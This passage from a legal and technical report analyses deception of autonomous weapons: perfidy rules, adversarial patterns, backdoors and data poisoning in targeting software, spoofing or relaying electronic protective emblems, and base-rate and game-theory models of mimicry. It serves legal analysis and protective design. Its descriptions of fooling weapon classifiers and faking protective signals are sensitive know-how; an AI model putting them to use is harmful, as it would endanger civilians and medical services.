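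Other rules fill part of the gap. Article 38 already forbids the misuse of protective signals, whether a person or a machine receives them. Price would go further and extend the emblem rules to images, such as stickers, designed to look like a red cross to a machine but not to people. This would cover false emblems without changing the meaning of confidence. It wouldn't cover a pattern that makes a weapon classify soldiers as civilians, because civilians have no emblem, and the paradox is strongest in that case.

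Price's comparison with passwords supports White and colleagues' position on medical codes. Price accepts that flags and emblems deserve more protection than passwords because flags and emblems can't work if they are secret or constantly changing. An ambulance's code has the same limitation, since every party must know it.

White and colleagues confine their argument to deliberate deception. If a learning system discovers by itself that a certain signal makes enemy weapons hold fire, its users may not have intended to betray anyone's confidence. A state could also claim that a planned deception was such an accident. Disproving this claim would probably require access to the system and its design records, which investigators may never get.

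### Four deceptions compared

Suppose two states that have joined the Protocol are at war, and one deceives an autonomous weapon that no operator is watching. In the first three cases below, the deceiver then kills soldiers the weapon was defending.

| Deception | Does it fake a legal protection? | Perfidy if a human must be deceived? | Perfidy on the functional reading? | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
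| A troop carrier sends a false medical code | Yes | No | Yes | Article 38, if the treaty recognises the signal |
| A pattern makes a tank register as a bus | Arguably | No | Possibly, if the designer wanted a civilian label | No specific ban |
| An aircraft gives a false friendly IFF reply | No | No | No | Article 39, but only on a broad reading |
| A dummy tank draws fire | No | No | No | Precautions to protect nearby civilians |

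The troop carrier is the easiest case on the functional reading, but Article 38 may not apply to it. Codes for road vehicles need a special agreement, and without one a court might decide that the carrier had not misused a recognised signal. White and colleagues describe a harder variant, in which the deceiver broadcasts what sounds like random noise but the enemy's software classifies it as a medical convoy. The deceiver has not copied a protective signal, so the case depends entirely on what counts as confidence.

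The tank is a harder case because the pattern's designer may not have intended the software to label it a "bus". Many adversarial patterns only stop software from recognising a vehicle, which resembles camouflage. Kwik distinguishes this from making the software assign a protected label. The deceiver often can't see which label the enemy's software produces, so design notes or test results may be the best evidence of intent. Lawyers also disagree about military objects disguised as civilian ones, even when the disguise deceives people rather than software. The 2008 killing of the Hezbollah leader Imad Mughniyah in Damascus, by a bomb in what looked like a civilian vehicle, prompted such a debate. The treaty's example is feigning "civilian, non-combatant status", a phrase that fits people better than buses.

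The IFF reply isn't perfidy on either reading, because pretending to be a friend doesn't fake a legal protection. CCDCOE considers a similar case, in which one side hacks its enemy's tracking system and swaps the markers for friendly and hostile troops. The enemy's pilots call off an air strike, and soldiers on their own side die as a result. CCDCOE concludes that this isn't perfidy, because the law of war doesn't protect armed forces from fratricide.

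Using the swapped markers might still violate Article 39. On a narrow reading, the article covers only visible objects such as flags and uniforms, not codes and passwords. On a broader reading, it also covers symbols on a screen that represent a state's forces. Even the broader reading would be hard to apply to an autonomous weapon that checks an IFF reply internally without displaying a symbol.

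The dummy tank is an ordinary ruse, and the treaty mentions decoys by name. The remaining legal problem is where its owner puts it.

### Who is the attacker when a deceived weapon hits civilians?

When an enemy deceives a weapon, the weapon's user normally remains the attacker, with an attacker's duties to verify the target, take precautions, and call off an attack that would cause excessive harm to civilians. For example, if the enemy misleads a crew into bombing the wrong place, the attack is still the crew's.

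But the deceiver may sometimes also be an attacker. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence, and a printed pattern isn't itself violent. Specialists in cyber operations faced the same problem with computer code, and many now ask whether an operation has violent effects. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* quotes one government's position that disabling a military air traffic control system is an attack if the resulting deaths are foreseeable.

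Taking over a weapon completely is the simplest case. Under Rule 45 of the Oslo Manual, a person who seizes control of an enemy weapon becomes responsible for its use, to the extent of that control and for as long as it lasts. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a state hacks an incoming missile and redirects it, killing civilians, so that the state can accuse the enemy of a war crime. Under Rule 45, the hackers would be responsible for that strike as if they had fired the missile themselves.

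Adversarial patterns give a deceiver partial control over an autonomous weapon by changing how it classifies something, but the user still decides where and when to send it. Kwik describes a force that makes such a weapon classify handbags as rifles near a busy market, drawing fire away from the force's own soldiers. The user can't see anything wrong with the bags, and the deceiver never touches the weapon.

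Kwik proposes asking what harm the deceiver intended or could reasonably foresee. His answer depends on what the deceiver was trying to achieve.

| What the deceiver wants the weapon to do | Example | Is the deception an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Hit its own side | Friendly tanks register as enemy tanks | Yes |
| Hit civilians | Villagers receive bags that register as weapons | Yes |
| Waste its fire on anything | Handbags register as rifles while troops advance | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |
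| Overlook the deceiver's troops | A pattern on uniforms hides soldiers | Usually not |
| Make more mistakes of any kind | Corrupted training data lowers accuracy | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |

If the deceiver hands out the bags so that the weapon will kill shoppers and discredit its owner, the deceiver is deliberately attacking civilians. If the aim is only to divert fire from soldiers, the deceiver may not care what the weapon hits instead. Kwik would still call it an attack, since anyone could foresee that people would be carrying the bags. The deceiver would then have to obey the rules on attacks, and those rules would prohibit the plan in a crowded market. Putting the same pattern on empty crates in an open field with nobody nearby would be an ordinary ruse.

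Kwik goes further in the middle case than the Oslo Manual does as he reads it. The manual makes a hacker responsible for choosing a target or intending indiscriminate attacks. If the hacker only foresees such attacks, Kwik takes the manual to leave the attacker's duties with the weapon's user, though the hacker may have neglected other precautions. The manual's wording is less clear than his reading suggests, because the passage about foreseeable attacks refers back to a case in which the hacker intends the harm. The passage is also about hacking, so Kwik applies it to a pattern on a bag by analogy.

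William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, draws the line differently. When someone deflects an attack without choosing where it should go, he calls it a parry and holds the original attacker responsible. This fits a soldier who jams a missile seconds before impact, but it fits the handbags less well because the person who distributes them has time to think about who will carry them.

Timing affects what a deceiver can foresee. Someone who corrupts training data may not know when, where or against whom the enemy will use the finished weapon, while someone who triggers a hidden backdoor can choose the moment and see who is nearby. Kwik therefore considers backdoors the most likely to count as attacks and general data poisoning much less likely to. A person who puts a pattern on a stranger's truck to make a weapon identify it as a rocket launcher would be attacking a civilian vehicle.

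Kwik would give the deceiver an attacker's duties mainly because the weapon's user may be unable to detect the deception before people die. Someone should have to consider the risk to civilians beforehand, and the deceiver is better placed to do it. This is sensible, but no treaty imposes these duties on deceivers, and lawyers haven't settled how certain a harm must be to count as foreseeable.

The test also creates a problem with decoys. A missile fired at a dummy tank in a village square will foreseeably hurt the people around it, so by the same reasoning, placing the dummy could be an attack. Kwik focuses on patterns that people can't perceive, whereas a soldier might notice that a tank is made of plywood. For an autonomous weapon, however, a good decoy may be just as hard to detect as a pattern. Treating the two tricks differently would be odd if they expose the same villagers to the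 same danger.

### Why the other side's violation is no excuse

Giving the deceiver new duties doesn't cancel those of the weapon's user. Under Article 51(8) of the Protocol, when one side violates the rules protecting civilians from attack, the other must still meet its own obligations towards them, including the duty to take precautions. An army can't ignore civilians just because the enemy is using them as human shields, or the shoppers just because the enemy gave them the bags.

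Kwik accepts this, although he also writes of responsibility "transferring" to the deceiver, which could suggest that the user no longer bears any. Judging each side by its own conduct is clearer. Suppose a gun guarding a base shoots three civilians carrying patterned bags on Monday. If the user had tested the gun properly and had no reason to expect the trick, the user may have broken no rule, while the deceiver has attacked civilians. By Tuesday the user knows about the bags. If the user then leaves the gun switched on near the market without fixing the problem, the user violates the law, even though the enemy caused the problem.

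The user's duty covers only deceptions that are foreseeable and identifiable. More clothing patterns now fall into that category because researchers have published attacks that use them for years. A user has to consider known tricks before launching a weapon that can't be recalled. The legal review that new weapons must pass (covered in the section on the standard of discrimination) may happen too early to catch a trick that the enemy invents later.

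Article 51(8) also limits how an army may respond to perfidy. If enemy fighters using fake ambulances have killed its soldiers, the army may inspect vehicles, demand a second identifying sign or keep its troops farther from the road, but it may not program its weapons to attack every ambulance.

### Precautions when the deception is not an attack

A deceiver has duties towards civilians even when the trick is a lawful ruse. Article 57(1) requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, not only in attacks. Article 58 requires each side, as far as feasible, to move civilians under its control away from military objectives, to avoid placing those objectives in densely populated areas, and to protect civilians from the other dangers of military operations. An army that can choose where to put its dummy tanks should therefore put them far from any houses.

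These duties are weaker than an attacker's. In particular, a deceiver who isn't attacking does not have to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. So Kwik's classification matters in practice. If distributing the handbags is an attack, the deceiver must apply that test and follow every other rule on attacks. Otherwise, only the more general duties apply, though Kwik thinks even these forbid a trick that will obviously send a weapon on a rampage in a crowded street.

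Article 58 can also apply to the weapon's user. A gun that guards a village endangers the user's own civilians if the enemy can make it fire on them, so the user has to keep monitoring it and intervene when it malfunctions.

Some deceptions make a weapon detect civilians who aren't there. A weapon might be programmed to cancel an attack if it detects too many civilians near the target, and an enemy could make it detect dozens of people on an empty roof. Kwik is inclined to think this isn't human shielding, because no person is at risk, but he sees reasonable arguments on both sides.

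### Criminal responsibility

Only some breaches of these rules are war crimes by an individual. Under Article 85 of the Protocol, the grave breaches include wilfully attacking civilians, knowingly launching an indiscriminate attack that will cause excessive harm, and perfidiously using the red cross or another recognised protective sign. Each counts as a grave breach only if it causes death or serious injury. The person who hands out bags to get shoppers killed could commit the first of these crimes without operating a weapon.

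The International Criminal Court can try people for killing or wounding "treacherously" in both international and civil wars. Its definition refers to the confidence or belief of persons, so a prosecutor would struggle to convict someone who had deceived only software. Misusing protective emblems in a way that leads to death or serious injury is a separate crime, and it doesn't require anyone to have believed the emblem. That would be an easier charge against someone who painted a red cross on a troop carrier, but a false radio code might not count as an emblem. The University of Nottingham's *Killing or wounding treacherously individuals belonging to the hostile nation or army* shows that the US federal war crimes statute covers treacherous killing and wounding by referring to the Hague Regulations of 1907.

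On the user's side, responsibility is spread over more people. The Oslo Manual says that everyone involved in an operation is responsible for their own role. For remotely piloted aircraft, it lists the operator, the mission commander and those who prepared the software, loaded the data or gave legal advice. Ordinary negligence is usually a matter for military discipline, whereas gross negligence, recklessness or intent can be criminal. A programmer who made an honest mistake is unlikely to be a war criminal, but a commander who knew that a weapon was shooting people with handbags and sent it back to the market might be one.

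A death can therefore be unlawful without anyone being guilty of a crime. States are separately responsible for everything their armed forces do. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a state that breaks the rules may have to pay compensation, even if no court can identify which of its programmers, officers or hackers was to blame. The victims would still need evidence of which side broke the rules. The Oslo Manual warns that if a weapon crashes into civilians while two enemies are fighting for control of it, it may be impossible to hold either one responsible.

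## Whether protective signs can be made hard to fake

Courts rarely punish anyone for faking a protective sign, so the law alone won't keep false signs off the battlefield. Engineers have therefore proposed adding secret codes and digital signatures, which are harder for an enemy to copy than a painted sign.

### The signs in use today

Hospitals and ambulances mostly rely on a painted red cross, red crescent or red crystal. By the 1970s the ICRC had concluded that a visual emblem was no longer enough by itself. Annex I of Additional Protocol I adds signals that work when nobody can see the paint. Medical aircraft can show a flashing blue light. Medical transports can announce their call sign, position and route by radio, answer radar queries with an agreed code, or send an underwater sound signal to submarines. The annex also recommends painting the red part of the emblem over a black primer,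 which makes it easier to detect in infrared.

None of these signs contains a secret, so anyone with paint, a blue lamp or a radio can imitate them. They are also easy to miss. In *A next-generation protective emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024) estimate that sensors can recognise painted signs from about 100 metres. The paper shows two British armoured vehicles of the same type, one belonging to engineers and the other to medics, that are hard to tell apart except by the medics' small crosses.

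Most medical charities display their own logos instead of the red cross, as Fainchtein notes in *DIEM Use Cases and Requirements* (2026), a working draft on electronic emblems. Customary law still protects these charities if a combatant can reasonably understand what the logo means, but a weapon would have to recognize every logo.

Aid groups also give armies their convoys' routes and coordinates in advance. On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones killed seven workers from World Central Kitchen, a charity which had coordinated its convoy's route in Gaza with the Israeli army. The army said that the drone crew could not see the logos on the vehicles' roofs in the dark.

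### The Kunduz hospital

On 3 October 2015, a US gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran it, had sent the hospital's coordinates to the US military, most recently four days earlier. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list.

According to the US military's investigation, the crew had taken off more than an hour early without the list. Some of the aircraft's communications equipment then failed, so the crew could not receive electronic messages in flight. The intended target was a building the Taliban had seized, but the coordinates the crew entered led to an open field more than 300 metres away. The crew looked nearby for a large building that matched the target's description and chose the hospital.

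A minute before firing, the aircrew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched an entry on it. MSF telephoned about 12 minutes into the attack, which lasted roughly half an hour.

Software could have compared the coordinates with the list almost instantly, which is a good argument for giving autonomous weapons a registry of protected sites. But the gunship's other problems could affect an autonomous weapon too. The weapon might take off with an old list, lose its radio link or miscalculate a position.

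A registry also protects hospitals only if the attacker wants to spare them. Hinck and colleagues cite the al-Atareb hospital in Syria, which came under attack in 2021 even though its coordinates had been shared. An attacker who wants to destroy hospitals can use a registry as a target list.

### A beacon, a registry and a tag

Hinck and colleagues work at institutions of the German armed forces, and the German defence ministry funded their proposal. It would identify a hospital in four steps:

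1. **Beacon:** The hospital constantly broadcasts its position and a secure code by radar.
2. **Position:** The weapon uses satellite navigation to work out where it is in relation to the hospital.
3. **Registry:** The weapon asks a database whether a protected site is registered there and whether the code is authentic.
4. **Tag:** The weapon sends a radio signal to an electronic tag at the hospital. If the tag replies, the weapon abandons the attack and leaves the area.

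Each step can fail by accident or because of an enemy.

| Step | Accidental failure | What an enemy could do |
|---|---|---|
| Beacon | A power cut silences it | Jam it, or rebroadcast a recorded code |
| Position | The weapon loses its satellite signal | Spoof the signal |
| Registry | The weapon has no radio link, or the entry is out of date | Jam the link, or register a barracks as a clinic |
| Tag | Walls or other radio signals block the reply | Relay the reply to protect a building next door |

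Suppose each step works 95% of the time and the failures are independent. All four then work about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), so a weapon that required all of them would fail to recognise almost one real hospital in five. In practice, the failures may not be independent, since one power cut could disable both the beacon and the tag. If the weapon spared any site that passed at least one step, it would recognise more hospitals, but an enemy would have to fake only one signal.

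There is also little time to react. In their 2023 version, Hinck and colleagues give radio tags a maximum range of about 2 km. A missile flying at 250 metres a second covers that distance in eight seconds, and one flying at five times the speed of sound covers it in just over one. The long-range beacon could give up to 30 seconds' notice. They suggest this might be enough to evacuate the building, but that seems unrealistic for patients in surgery.

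If the database doesn't respond, they suggest asking a human operator, but the weapon would need a working radio link for that too. They also acknowledge that even a pause could give someone faking the signal time to shoot the weapon down. Misuse would be hard to prove because nobody can photograph a false radio signal, and a drone may never report that it spared a target.

The registry doesn't work for ambulances, which have no fixed position. Hinck and colleagues would give armoured ambulances short-range tags, since a powerful beacon would reveal where they were. For field hospitals, they also suggest arranging the tents or containers in a large cross that a missile's terrain-mapping radar could recognise. The cross needs no power or radio link, but anyone could copy it.

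### Tagging every weapon

For people on foot, Hinck and colleagues propose the reverse, in which every handheld weapon would carry a radio tag and autonomous weapons would treat anyone without a tag as protected. One advantage is that civilians would not need any equipment. If a tag failed, an autonomous weapon would spare a soldier instead of killing a civilian.

The proposal depends on soldiers keeping tags on their guns that make them targets. A soldier could break the tag or wrap it in metal foil and then count as protected. Manufacturers everywhere would have to fit tags, and governments would have to retrofit existing guns. The Small Arms Survey, a research organisation in Geneva, estimated in 2018 that the world had more than a billion firearms, most of them in civilian hands. If an army's enemy removed its tags, the army would probably stop using the rule, because its weapons would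 have almost nothing left to attack.

A tag shows only that a gun is nearby, and medics, farmers and soldiers who have just surrendered may also be near guns. An enemy could hide a tag in a civilian's car to draw an attack. Hinck and colleagues suggest that software could learn how wounded or surrendering soldiers move, but the study they cite used tags to detect unusual behaviour by elderly people at home, which is a very different task from recognising surrender in combat.

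Some people doubt that tags would make soldiers much easier to find, since armies have other ways to track them. But if an autonomous weapon could read a tag from 2 km away, enemy artillery spotters could read it just as easily, which would give soldiers another reason to remove it.

### How a signature authenticates a mark

The ICRC leads a project to create a digital emblem that would mark the computers and online services of hospitals and aid organisations so that military hackers spare them. The emblem would not protect a building from a drone, but it is useful here because its designers have worked out in detail how to authenticate a protective mark.

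*ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) describes the main prototype, the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), which uses digital signatures. A hospital signs messages with its private key, and anyone can check them with its public key. If someone changes a signed message, the check fails.

ADEM combines two signed statements:

- **Endorsement:** An authority, such as a government, states that a public key belongs to a particular hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems.
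- **Emblem:** The hospital states that a particular computer or service is protected between two dates.

The checker needs the authority's public key in advance. It uses that key to verify the endorsement, which contains the hospital's public key, and then uses the hospital's key to verify the emblem. It must also check that the emblem names the right computer, that neither the endorsement nor the emblem has expired, and that nobody has revoked the keys.

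This solves a problem with IFF, where any device that checks replies has to carry secret keys. A weapon checking signatures would carry only public keys, so an enemy who captured the weapon could not use its keys to forge emblems. The signatures may not stay secure indefinitely, because the specification's example uses a type that a sufficiently large quantum computer could forge. A lasting system would need newer algorithms.

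### Checking without warning the target

An attacker won't check for an emblem if doing so warns the target. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists undetectable checking as a possible requirement. If checks were detectable, an army could put emblems on its computers to get warning of an attack. The German proposal has this weakness because the weapon has to query both the registry and the tag.

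*Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a hacker to check secretly whether a computer is protected. The design assumes that the hacker already has a program running on the computer. That program opens an ordinary encrypted connection to the hacker's server. A secure area of the computer's processor adds a proof of protection to every such connection, so neither the processor nor the computer's owner can identify which one is a check. This adds about 144 milliseconds to each connection.

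A drone approaching an ambulance could listen for a signed broadcast from it, even though it can't install a program on the ambulance first. The ambulance could broadcast its name, its position and the time every second, with a new signature each time. The drone could verify these messages without transmitting anything. An enemy who recorded a message could reuse it for only about a second, provided the drone's clock was right.

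The enemy could still rebroadcast each message immediately from a truck nearby. To detect this, the weapon would have to measure where the signal came from and compare that with the position stated in the message. Sending a fresh challenge, as in IFF, would remove the need for an accurate clock but would reveal the weapon.

Long-range radio links may also be too slow to send all the data. Hinck and colleagues note that a standard digital certificate, which serves as an endorsement, is 1–2 kilobytes. At 2,400 bits a second, sending 2 kilobytes takes almost seven seconds. The weapon could instead store the certificates before launch and receive only the short signed messages.

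### What a genuine mark can hide

A valid signature shows that someone used an authorised key to issue the mark, but not who is using the key now or what is inside the vehicle.

| Problem | Does the signature check catch it? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| Someone without a key invents a mark | Yes | Nothing else needed |
| A thief steals the hospital's key | Only after revocation or expiry | Short-lived endorsements |
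| Soldiers move an ambulance's transmitter to a troop carrier | No | Checking the vehicle's appearance and route |
| A real ambulance carries ammunition | No | Inspection |
| An authority knowingly endorses a barracks | No | Endorsements from several authorities |

Liskij and colleagues identify a similar problem with ADEM. A dishonest administrator can give an unprotected computer the address of a protected one, or route its traffic through the protected one. Their own design ties the proof to a physical processor, but they acknowledge that researchers have extracted secret keys from such hardware. Someone who extracted a key could copy the emblem.

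Revocation works only if the weapon receives notice of it. The example emblem in Linker's specification lasts about 31 days, and someone who has stolen the hospital's key can sign new emblems until the endorsement expires. If endorsements lasted only a day, a stolen key would soon be useless, but a hospital that lost its internet connection for two days would have no valid emblem. A weapon should therefore be programmed to check again when it finds an expired emblem, especially one that was valid recently.

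### Who issues and revokes marks

Hinck and colleagues want a central, neutral authority and suggest the ICRC, but Fainchtein requires that no central authority control the use of digital emblems. States, other parties to a conflict and other competent bodies could all authorise them. Fainchtein's approach fits existing law better, because no single organisation currently decides which hospitals may display a red cross.

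But each army must then decide whose endorsements to accept. A government fighting a rebel group may refuse to recognise the group's signature, even on an emblem for a real clinic. An endorsement from a medical charity could help if both sides trust the charity. The rebels would also need the software and current lists of keys to check the government's emblems.

A central authority could revoke a single emblem or, as Hinck and colleagues suggest, every emblem belonging to a side that cheats. Revoking them all would be dangerous because hospitals that hadn't cheated would lose their emblems too, although they would keep their legal protection. Revoking only the misused emblem is slower and requires an investigation, but it doesn't endanger patients who had no part in the fraud.

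A hospital may also want to remove its own mark. Fainchtein warns that bearing an emblem can increase the risk of attack, so issuers must be able to remove theirs. Medics in Ukraine have told reporters that they removed red crosses from their vehicles because the crosses drew fire.

Digital marks could at least help investigators after an attack. Fainchtein and colleagues distinguish proof that a mark was available from proof that the attacker looked it up or verified it. A public record could prove that the mark was available without exposing the weapon. But attackers could not check marks secretly if the hospital received proof of the lookup, so the best evidence of a check might be a log held by the attacker, who has an obvious reason to destroy it.

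### Progress by late 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group on digital emblems. Its charter, *Digital Emblems (diem)*, limits the first standard to things identified by an internet domain name. It excludes discovery by QR code, Bluetooth or other short-range signals, which would be closer to what a vehicle needs. The group planned a final call for comments on its requirements in November 2025 but was still revising them in July 2026. The requirements were then the only document it had adopted, according to the IETF list, and an architecture and a protocol are supposed to follow.

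Diplomatic support for the digital emblem has moved faster. The International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent backed the idea in October 2024, and the parties to the 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property did so in December 2025. The ICRC began the project's operational phase on 9 July 2026. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) reports that only a prototype existed then and that it was still undecided who would certify humanitarian organisations. In November, the project was among the cases selected for presentation at the World Internet Conference in China, according to the ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026).

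States could give an electronic emblem legal force by adding it to Annex I. An early IETF draft notes that the Protocol has a streamlined amendment process to keep up with technology. An amendment would not bind countries outside the Protocol, and no treaty yet requires weapons to detect such an emblem.

### People who will never carry a mark

Most civilians have no protective sign and don't legally need one to be protected. Giving everyone a transmitter would be impractical, and people would lose its protection when the battery ran out or they fled without it. Someone would also have to keep a register. In occupied territory that might be the occupying army, which could then track the whole population. Hinck and colleagues themselves warn of constant surveillance of soldiers and civilians.

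Like better IFF, better marks could make unmarked people less safe. If a weapon reliably spares every marked clinic in a town, its user may be more willing to send it there, even though the families in the surrounding houses have no marks.

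## What error rates remain when the enemy adapts

Most people near a weapon carry no protective mark, so their safety depends on how often the weapon mistakes them for enemies. Even if that error rate is low, most of the weapon's targets can be people mistaken for enemies when real enemies are rare. An enemy who learns which cues the weapon uses can also raise the error rate.

### How many hostile labels are right

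The base rate, b, is the share of all the targets a system meets that really are enemy. Let d be the detection rate, the share of enemies that the system labels hostile, and f the false-hostile rate for friendly and protected targets. The probability that a target labelled hostile really is hostile is

P = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The Defense Science Board put the ratio for the Patriot batteries in 2003 at 4,000 friendly aircraft to one enemy missile. Suppose a hypothetical system detects 99% of missiles and mislabels 0.1% of friendly aircraft as hostile. For each missile, it raises on average 0.99 correct alarms and 4,000 × 0.001 = 4 false ones, so only 0.99/4.99 of its alarms, or about one in five, are correct. Detecting every missile would barely change this. For 99% of alarms to be correct, the system could raise only 0.01 false alarms per missile, so it could mislabel only 0.01/4,000 of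 friendly aircraft, or 2.5 in a million.

| Friendly or protected targets per enemy | Share of hostile labels that are right, with the same sensor | False-hostile rate needed for 99% to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.6% | 1 in 400 |
| 100 | 91% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4,000 | 20% | 1 in 400,000 |

The same sensor can therefore be excellent in one place and dangerous in another. Computer network defenders have a similar problem because, as Stefan Axelsson pointed out in 2000, attacks are rare among huge numbers of harmless events. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the field still has no clear idea how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

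The Patriots did better than the illustrative system, since nine of their 11 targets were missiles. The other two were friendly aircraft, and three people died. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But several batteries could observe the same aircraft, and the Defense Science Board estimates that there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, which makes the error rate roughly one in a million per sighting. An error rate therefore means little unless its source states whether it is per flight, per sighting or per hour. Both rates count only mistaken firings, so they leave out any false alarms that crews rejected.

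### When fighters look like civilians

So far d and f have been fixed, but people who want to avoid attack can change how they look. Suppose 20% of the people in an area are enemy fighters. To the weapon's software, 95% of civilians look civilian, while the other 5% look like fighters, perhaps because they are carrying long tools. A share s of the fighters imitates civilians successfully. The probability that a civilian-looking person is an enemy is then

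P = 0.2s / (0.2s + 0.8 × 0.95)

| Share of fighters who imitate civilians (s) | Chance that a civilian-looking person is an enemy | Chance that a fighter-looking person is an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 83% |
| 50% | 12% | 71% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% |

The software is equally good in all three rows. In the last row, fighters look civilian exactly as often as civilians do, so appearance doesn't help distinguish them, and the weapon would do just as well using only the base rate.

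An attacker who keeps losing soldiers to fighters in civilian clothes may be tempted to start attacking people who look civilian. If half the fighters are disguised, a crowd of 1,000 contains 860 people who look civilian, and 100 of them are fighters. Attacking all 860 would kill 7.6 civilians for every fighter.

Imitation also weakens the case for attacking people who look like fighters. In the same crowd, a weapon that attacks only those people hits 198 fighters and 40 civilians when 1% of fighters are in disguise. When half are in disguise, it hits 100 fighters and the same 40 civilians. The attack then achieves about half as much, so it is harder to justify as proportionate. The attacker needs a different cue, such as whether a person is firing, because reading clothing more accurately would not expose a good disguise.

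Decoys have the same effect on identifying objects. If an enemy parks 30 perfect dummy tanks among 10 real ones, a "tank" label is right a quarter of the time, however good the sensor is.

A workshop text from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, distinguishes three parties to such imitation: the mimic, the dupe who is deceived, and the model who is copied. Here the models are civilians, who bear much of the risk though they have no part in the deception. Once people expect imitation, even a genuine sign can mislead them. According to the text, some rogue policemen in Iraq kept their uniforms on while committing violence, counting on witnesses to take them for insurgents disguised as police.

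### Deception as a game

The share of fighters in disguise depends partly on how the other side responds. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (Fearon, 2013) models this as a game that resembles bluffing in poker. One of its examples is a member of the IRA, the Irish republican armed group, posing as a non-combatant.

In the model, a government meets people who display some sign of being harmless. It can accept the sign or pay a cost, K, to investigate. Accepting a mimic costs it L, and an investigation exposes a mimic with probability q. Investigating is worthwhile only if the share of mimics among the people displaying the sign is above

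K / (Lq)

Suppose K is 1, L is 50 and q is 0.8. The threshold is 1/40, or 2.5%. If fewer than 2.5% are mimics, the government has little reason to check, so more fighters start to imitate civilians. If more than 2.5% are, checks increase and some fighters stop imitating them. As long as the government checks some people but not everyone, the share of mimics settles at 2.5%. In the crowd above, that would mean about 10% of the fighters were in disguise.

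The formula doesn't include how much fighters gain from passing as civilians. Doubling L, the damage a missed mimic does, halves the share of mimics because the government checks more. The average loss per person stays at K/q, or 1.25. Within this range, the government can reduce that loss only by making checks less burdensome or more accurate.

The other outcomes are less stable for the defender. If mimics are too few or checks too burdensome, the government checks nobody, and everyone who would gain from imitating civilians does so. Fearon thinks this may fit the IRA, since questioning people at random would rarely have exposed an operative. If passing as a civilian is very valuable and checks are unreliable, many fighters do it even when the government checks everyone.

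Committing in advance to check everyone can deter more fighters from posing as civilians than deciding case by case whom to check. But if this works, the checks catch few people and look like a waste of effort, so the government is tempted to drop them. A machine could keep to such a rule more easily than a bored sentry.

Fearon assumes, however, that an investigation never mistakes a genuine civilian for a mimic. The model therefore supports a closer look, such as a second camera angle or a spoken instruction, but not any check that could end in shooting an innocent person. The government must also know how good its checks are. Fearon points out that a successful mimic usually leaves no trace, so a government can easily overestimate its skill and check too little.

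Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, study a sender who knows a secret and a receiver who has to guess it. A detector sometimes exposes the sender's lies and sometimes raises a false alarm. Because the sender always gains when the receiver guesses wrong, messages never fully reveal the truth in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. If every sender transmits the same message, the receiver has only the detector and the base rate to go on. When one kind of sender is overwhelmingly common, the receiver does best to ignore the detector as well.

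Pawlick and colleagues also found that tuning detectors to catch more lies made senders more honest, though it caused more false alarms. Tuning an autonomous weapon this way would be a mistake, because the proof assumes that the receiver's two kinds of error are equally bad and that every sender wants to deceive. Most civilians want the weapon to recognise them correctly, and the false alarms would harm them.

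Better sensors can also change the kind of deception an enemy chooses. In *Feints*, Hendricks and McAfee model an attacker who divides resources between a real attack and misdirection. The attacker always puts most of its resources into the real attack when the defender's information reveals little. When that information reveals a lot, the attacker feints only some of the time, but then commits more than half of its resources to the feint. A force that buys better sensors may therefore meet fewer but more elaborate decoys.

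*Human shields* (Humphreys, 2026), a set of slides on unfinished work, models fighters who choose how far to mix with civilians and a state that chooses how much force to use. When the state's ability to pick out fighters changes, fighters also change how much they mix, so civilian deaths could rise or fall. Violence in this model comes from uncertainty. If each side fully knows what the other is willing to do, fighters mix with civilians just up to the point where the state would attack, and no civilians die.

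None of these models was fitted to data on autonomous weapons. They are useful for identifying which quantities matter, but not for predicting how many fighters will disguise themselves.

### What makes a cue costly to fake

Biologists have long studied why some animal signals are reliable even though animals could gain by cheating. In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) argue that a signal stays honest when cheating would do the signaller more harm than good, and that an honest signal can be only a small burden. They reject a previously popular explanation that honest signals are themselves a heavy burden, like a peacock's train.

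Raised empty hands are a good example, because they put a soldier at very little disadvantage unless the soldier wants to keep fighting. But a truck full of troops can transmit an ambulance's radio code as easily as an ambulance can.

| Cue | What a faker needs | What the faker gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Painted sign | Paint | Almost nothing, since a marked truck can still carry troops |
| Radar emission | A transmitter that produces a convincing signal | Concealment, because the signal reveals where the transmitter is |
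| Firing at troops | A weapon and ammunition | Safety from return fire, and any claim to be harmless |

A painted sign is therefore only as reliable as people's willingness to obey the rules on its use. A radar emission is more expensive to produce, and a crew that sends one to pass as an air-defence battery risks being attacked. But that risk doesn't protect other people if the deceiver can shift it to them. Someone could buy a small transmitter and hide it in a stranger's car, which would expose the driver to a missile strike.

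Firing is the hardest of the three to fake because a person who really shoots at troops is attacking them. But an enemy can fake the evidence of firing, using a loudspeaker to reproduce the sound of a shot or a firework to produce a flash. The cue is hard to imitate only if the sensor measures something closely tied to the danger, such as a bullet's path traced back to the shooter. Even then, the weapon must attribute the shot to the right person.

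The difficulty of faking identity also changes over time. Imitating a commander's voice once took a skilled mimic, but now takes only cloning software. A designer who relied ten years ago on voices being hard to imitate would need to reconsider.

### Two sensors and one deception

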